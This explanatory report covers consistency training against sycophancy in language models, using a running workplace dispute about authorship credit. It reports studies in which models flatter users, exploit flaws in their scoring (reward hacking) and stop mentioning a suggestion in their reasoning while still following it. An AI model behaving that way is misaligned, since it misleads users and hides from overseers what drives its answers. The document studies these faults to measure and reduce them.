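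Each further round of training also made the model harsher. On general advice, after one round, Qwen3 8B endorsed the user's action in 83% of the answers that took an explicit side. That fell to 70% after two rounds and 45% after three. The human rate is a little over half. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the number of rounds and other settings using separate posts for which they knew the human rate, so the match is close partly because of when they stopped training.

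The main results are for the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the third-person rewrites contributed alongside the vetoes and the answers written from other people's viewpoints. The researchers also didn't compare verdicts on first-person and third-person versions of the same post. Their test with both parties' accounts is similar, but the accounts may differ in their facts as well as in who is telling them. The study is evidence that answers written from outside a dispute can help train a model to be less lenient towards new users, but it doesn't show that the model's judgment stopped depending on whose dispute it was.

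After the main training, Qwen3 8B sometimes replied as a character in the user's story instead of as an assistant, describing, for example, how its feelings had been hurt. This happened in 3.4% of its replies to requests for general advice and 26.7% of its replies to people who planned to cause harm. A further round of training that favoured replies in an assistant's voice reduced these rates to 0.6% and 4.9%.

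The researchers suspect that their loss formula caused the confusion. In their tuning experiments, raising α from 0 to 0.8 increased the confusion rate from 0.6% to 12.9%. That would make sense if the second term was training the model to copy the wording of answers it had written in Owen's or the manager's place. Rewriting the answers in the appropriate voice before training might have prevented some of the confusion.

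## When the same answer is the wrong goal

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to every version of a prompt, which is sometimes the wrong goal. A user's suggestion is sometimes right, the reference answer is sometimes wrong, and the person involved may need different advice than a stranger would. Developers can reasonably require the same verdict on what happened across versions, provided they also check that it is correct.

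### The case for rewarding agreement

Pres and colleagues make the general case for training on consistency. Because ordinary training scores each answer separately, they propose scoring answers to related prompts together, using a function φ that is 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version of the proposal, training maximises

ordinary score + λ × average φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

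They argue that this is practical because it is easier to check whether two answers agree than to write a good one. A language model can do the checking, and nobody has to supply the correct verdict on Nadia's quarrel. They also suggest that training on some kinds of consistency may make a model more consistent in general, much as training on some instructions helps it follow new ones. The evidence is mixed so far. Chua and colleagues' model learned to resist several new kinds of cue, but its answers were no more consistent across rewordings of the question.

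Pres and colleagues don't ask for perfect consistency. They keep the ordinary score in the formula to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They leave open when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid.

### Good suggestions lose their influence too

Most tests of consistency training use only suggestions that name a wrong answer. A model that learns to ignore every suggestion, including correct ones, gets a perfect score on such a test. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested correct suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to match saved answers, internal states, how often each answer was given, or attention patterns (which parts of the prompt the model draws on).

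The test for each trained model used new questions that it answered wrongly without a suggestion, both before and after training. Each question was then repeated with a suggestion, either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model adopted the suggestion before and after training. The figures before training differ slightly because each trained model had its own set of questions.

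| What training matched | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Internal states | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention patterns | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate of each answer | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Before training, a user who knew the answer could correct Gemma on about three in five of these questions. After training on saved answers, that fell to about one in 17. Training reduced the influence of good and bad suggestions alike. It didn't destroy an ability to tell them apart, because the models had barely distinguished between them before training.

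The training data also made it reasonable to learn to ignore suggestions. The suggestion was correct in only 239 of the 1,213 training questions, or about 20%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. And a suggestion like "I believe the answer is B" gives no reasons, so it is little help to a model that can't answer the question on its own.

The researchers tried to make the training more selective by using the correct answers to choose its targets. They kept saved answers that were right, corrected wrong ones when the suggestion was right, and dropped the rest. In Gemma, this weakened the training without making it more selective. The model followed correct suggestions 24 percentage points less often and wrong ones 23 points less often, compared with drops of 38 and 30 points after ordinary training on saved answers.

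The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Training on internal states removed 92% of the errors Gemma made by following wrong suggestions when the suggestion came before the question, as it had in training, but only 9% when it came at the end of the prompt. Training on saved answers with the suggestion in varied positions also reduced these errors when the suggestion came at the end. This matters for personal disputes because "I" and "my" can appear anywhere in the story.

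Training seems to have weakened, but not removed, the mechanism that carries a suggestion to the answer. In both models, this mechanism depends on a few attention heads, components that pass information between parts of a prompt. Resetting these heads to their state without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Both models were small and answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

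It would be more serious if models also ignored good evidence, and there are signs that they do. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested preference training, fine-tuning on examples and direct changes to internal states. Reducing a model's tendency to give in without evidence often made it less willing to correct a wrong answer when given evidence, even when the researchers trained for both goals together. Shapira and colleagues had also found that deference to users and deference to reliable sources tend to go together, and they recommend testing any treatment for sycophancy on both. Otherwise, a treatment that stops a model from deferring to Nadia's opinion might also make it disregard an email in which her manager named her as lead author.

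### A faulty reference answer

Consistency training can spread a fault if the reference answers already contain it. Suppose a model flatters in 30% of its answers to users and 50% of its reference answers. If training makes the first rate match the second, flattery in answers to users rises to 50%. If the starting rates were swapped, the same training would reduce it from 50% to 30%.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects models that already have a fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, into 108 versions, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs.

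Researchers made a model sycophantic by training it on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. They then tested it with wrong answers, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Other models learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, became broadly harmful after training on material such as risky financial advice, or relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

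The table shows how two methods changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points. Each figure is the average of 20 runs.

| Fault | Matching saved answers | Matching internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the scoring | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading patterns in reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Training on internal states reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 runs. For saved answers, sycophancy fell in seven of 20 runs, but this result is less certain because it could easily happen by chance. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy.

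Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite with the same two methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the reference answers. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary chat models, whose answers to plain questions were mostly not sycophantic. The deliberately faulty models often gave sycophantic answers even to the reference prompts, so training reinforced the fault.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by giving the sycophantic models better reference answers. Their sample reference prompt asks for a greatest common divisor, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The sycophantic models tended to answer with a fixed pattern of validation and praise, and perhaps they answered this prompt that way too.

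Two other results support the idea that the starting point matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been through pretraining before the researchers added the fault, but made almost no difference in their chat versions (−0.2 points). In a separate test on models that exploited their scoring, replacing some of the training answers with the original chat model's answers improved the results. Using a larger chat model's answers made the results worse, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better source of reference answers.

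The size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary models, because the faults were artificial and the results varied widely between runs. Africa and Mani's advice to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and test for it again afterwards still seems sensible. For disputes, a developer who uses the version about strangers as the reference should first check how well the model judges strangers, because a model that excuses almost everyone will learn to excuse users too.

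### Following a suggestion without mentioning it

Many models write out their reasoning, which people can read to see what influenced an answer. Imran and colleagues point out that training on saved answers can make this reasoning less informative. The saved answer was a response to a prompt with no suggestion, so it never mentions one. Training the model to reproduce that answer when the prompt does contain a suggestion discourages it from mentioning the suggestion, whether or not the suggestion still affects the answer.

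The model may learn to stop mentioning the suggestion more thoroughly than it learns to ignore it. For example, before training, it might have told Nadia, "I may be siding with you because I have heard only your account." After training, it could drop that warning and still side with her, which would make its answers look more independent than they are.

Training that matches only the verdict doesn't directly discourage such remarks. But Imran and colleagues don't assume it will always preserve them, since rate matching also made one of their two models less likely to mention the cue used in training.

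### One hundred disputes

Suppose researchers have 100 disputes with known correct verdicts. The first party alone was wrong in 40, the second party alone in 40, and both were wrong in 20. Three models each judge every dispute twice, once when it is presented as a quarrel between strangers and once when the user tells it as the first party.

The first model always answers "both were wrong". It never changes its verdict, but it is right only 20% of the time.

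The second model gives each verdict equally often in the two versions. But in 15 disputes, it blames the first party in the strangers' version and the second party in the user's version. In another 15, it does the reverse. At most one of two opposite verdicts can be right, so even if the model judges the other 70 disputes perfectly, at most 170 of its 200 answers are right.

The third model judges all the disputes between strangers correctly. When the first party is the user, it blames the second party in 20 of the 40 disputes where the user alone was at fault. In total, 180 of its 200 answers are correct.

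If a is the number of verdicts that move in the user's favour and b is the number that move against the user, then

reversals = a + b,
bias towards the user = a − b.

| Model | Accuracy | Reversals | Bias towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames both | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses in both directions | at most 85% | 30 | 0 |
| Excuses some users | 90% | 20 | 20 |

Researchers need to measure accuracy, reversals and bias separately, because any one of these measures would be misleading by itself. The model with no reversals is the least accurate, and the most accurate model is the only one that favours users. The model with the most reversals shows no bias.

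Combining them in one score can also go wrong. If we use accuracy as the ordinary score in Pres and colleagues' formula, the first model, which always blames both parties, scores 0.20 and the third scores 0.90 − 0.20λ. With λ at 1, the third model is well ahead, at 0.70. But if λ is above 3.5, the first model scores higher.

Something similar happened in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. After rate matching, Gemma answered D to 54% of the test questions that contained no suggestion. A model that favours D will often seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C. When suggestions came just after the answer options, the training appeared to remove 54% of the errors caused by following wrong suggestions. Under a stricter count that allowed for the preference for D, the reduction was only 18%.

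Some reversals happen by chance, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they repeated the same prompt. Researchers should therefore compare verdict rates over several runs of each dispute. An average across all disputes would not show the 30 reversals in the example.

Accuracy is harder to measure than reversals or bias in real disputes, so researchers could use invented disputes with a clear rule for judging accuracy, and real ones for measuring reversals and bias.

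### What can change with the owner

Some differences between a reply to Nadia and a reply about her are legitimate. Pres and colleagues would let a model adapt to values that users have stated or agreed to share, but not to traits that have no bearing on the question, such as perceived race or gender. We can apply the same test to ownership by asking whether it matters to the question that the quarrel is the user's own. The table compares Nadia with a colleague who asks about her quarrel.

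| What differs | If Nadia asks | If a colleague asks |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | She may know what the manager promised her | The colleague may have to guess |
| Aims and risk | She can say how much conflict she is willing to accept | The model shouldn't assume what she would accept |
| Consent | She can decide to give up her claim | The colleague should ask her before complaining for her |
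| Safety | If Owen has threatened her, the reply should first help her get safe | The reply should explain how to help her |
| Tone | The reply can acknowledge that she is upset | The reply can be more matter-of-fact |

Private knowledge is the main factor here that can properly change the verdict. If Nadia adds that the manager promised her first place, she changes the facts as well as the framing, so the two versions no longer need to get the same verdict. A fair test would include the promise in both.

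Her position may also make her more reliable on some points than on others. She knows who wrote the first draft, but she only suspects what Owen told the manager. The reliability of her claims depends on what she could observe, so the model should give them the same weight whether she is the user or a colleague is accurately reporting them.

Nadia's tolerance for risk and her aims, such as avoiding a fight with someone who shares her office, mainly affect what she should do next. Human advisers tend to favour ideals over practical concerns, so training a model to give her an outsider's advice could teach it to overlook difficulties she would have to live with.

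Nadia can consent to giving up her own claim to first place, but she can't consent on Owen's behalf to having his private messages shown to the manager. A user's involvement can also call for more caution. If Nadia were planning to hurt Owen, the model would need to respond to her as someone who might act, which it would not need to do if the same plan appeared in a story about strangers.

### Requiring the same verdict but not the same advice

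The best reply to these objections is to require invariance of the verdict alone. We can separate the two parts of an answer as

verdict = v(facts),
advice = a(facts, aims, risks, who is asking).

The verdict should stay the same when only the owner changes, but the advice may differ. If the company's rule gives first place to whoever wrote the first draft, the model could tell Nadia, "Your name should come first. Since you share an office with Owen, you could raise it with him before going to the manager." It could tell the colleague, "Nadia's name should come first. You could ask her whether she wants your help."

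A developer could train for this by rewarding only the verdict, as in rate matching, and letting the advice and tone vary. But this wouldn't stop a model from always blaming both parties or from copying a bad reference answer, so the training would also need disputes with known verdicts.

It also would not ensure that the model used good information from users. When Gupta and colleagues used rate matching, they rewarded only the choice of answer, but the models stopped following correct suggestions. A possible solution is to add pairs of prompts that differ in a relevant fact, such as an email showing that Owen wrote the first draft, and should therefore get different verdicts. Gupta and colleagues describe another study that rewarded correct answers on prompts where the suggestion was right half the time. Its models still did well when the suggestion was right.

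If the advice is allowed to differ between versions, a model could give a fair verdict and still encourage every user to press their claim. Researchers could detect this by adding Nadia's aims and circumstances to the colleague's version and asking what would be best for her. If the facts, aims and risks are the same, the model should usually recommend the same course of action, even if the colleague needs Nadia's permission to help.

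Some questions are hard to divide this way. Whether Nadia was wrong to go to the manager may depend on what she knew and what she feared would happen if she kept quiet, and whether she should leave her job is almost entirely a matter of advice. Developers can still require the model to describe the same facts and likely consequences to everyone who asks such questions, but there may be no separate verdict to hold constant.
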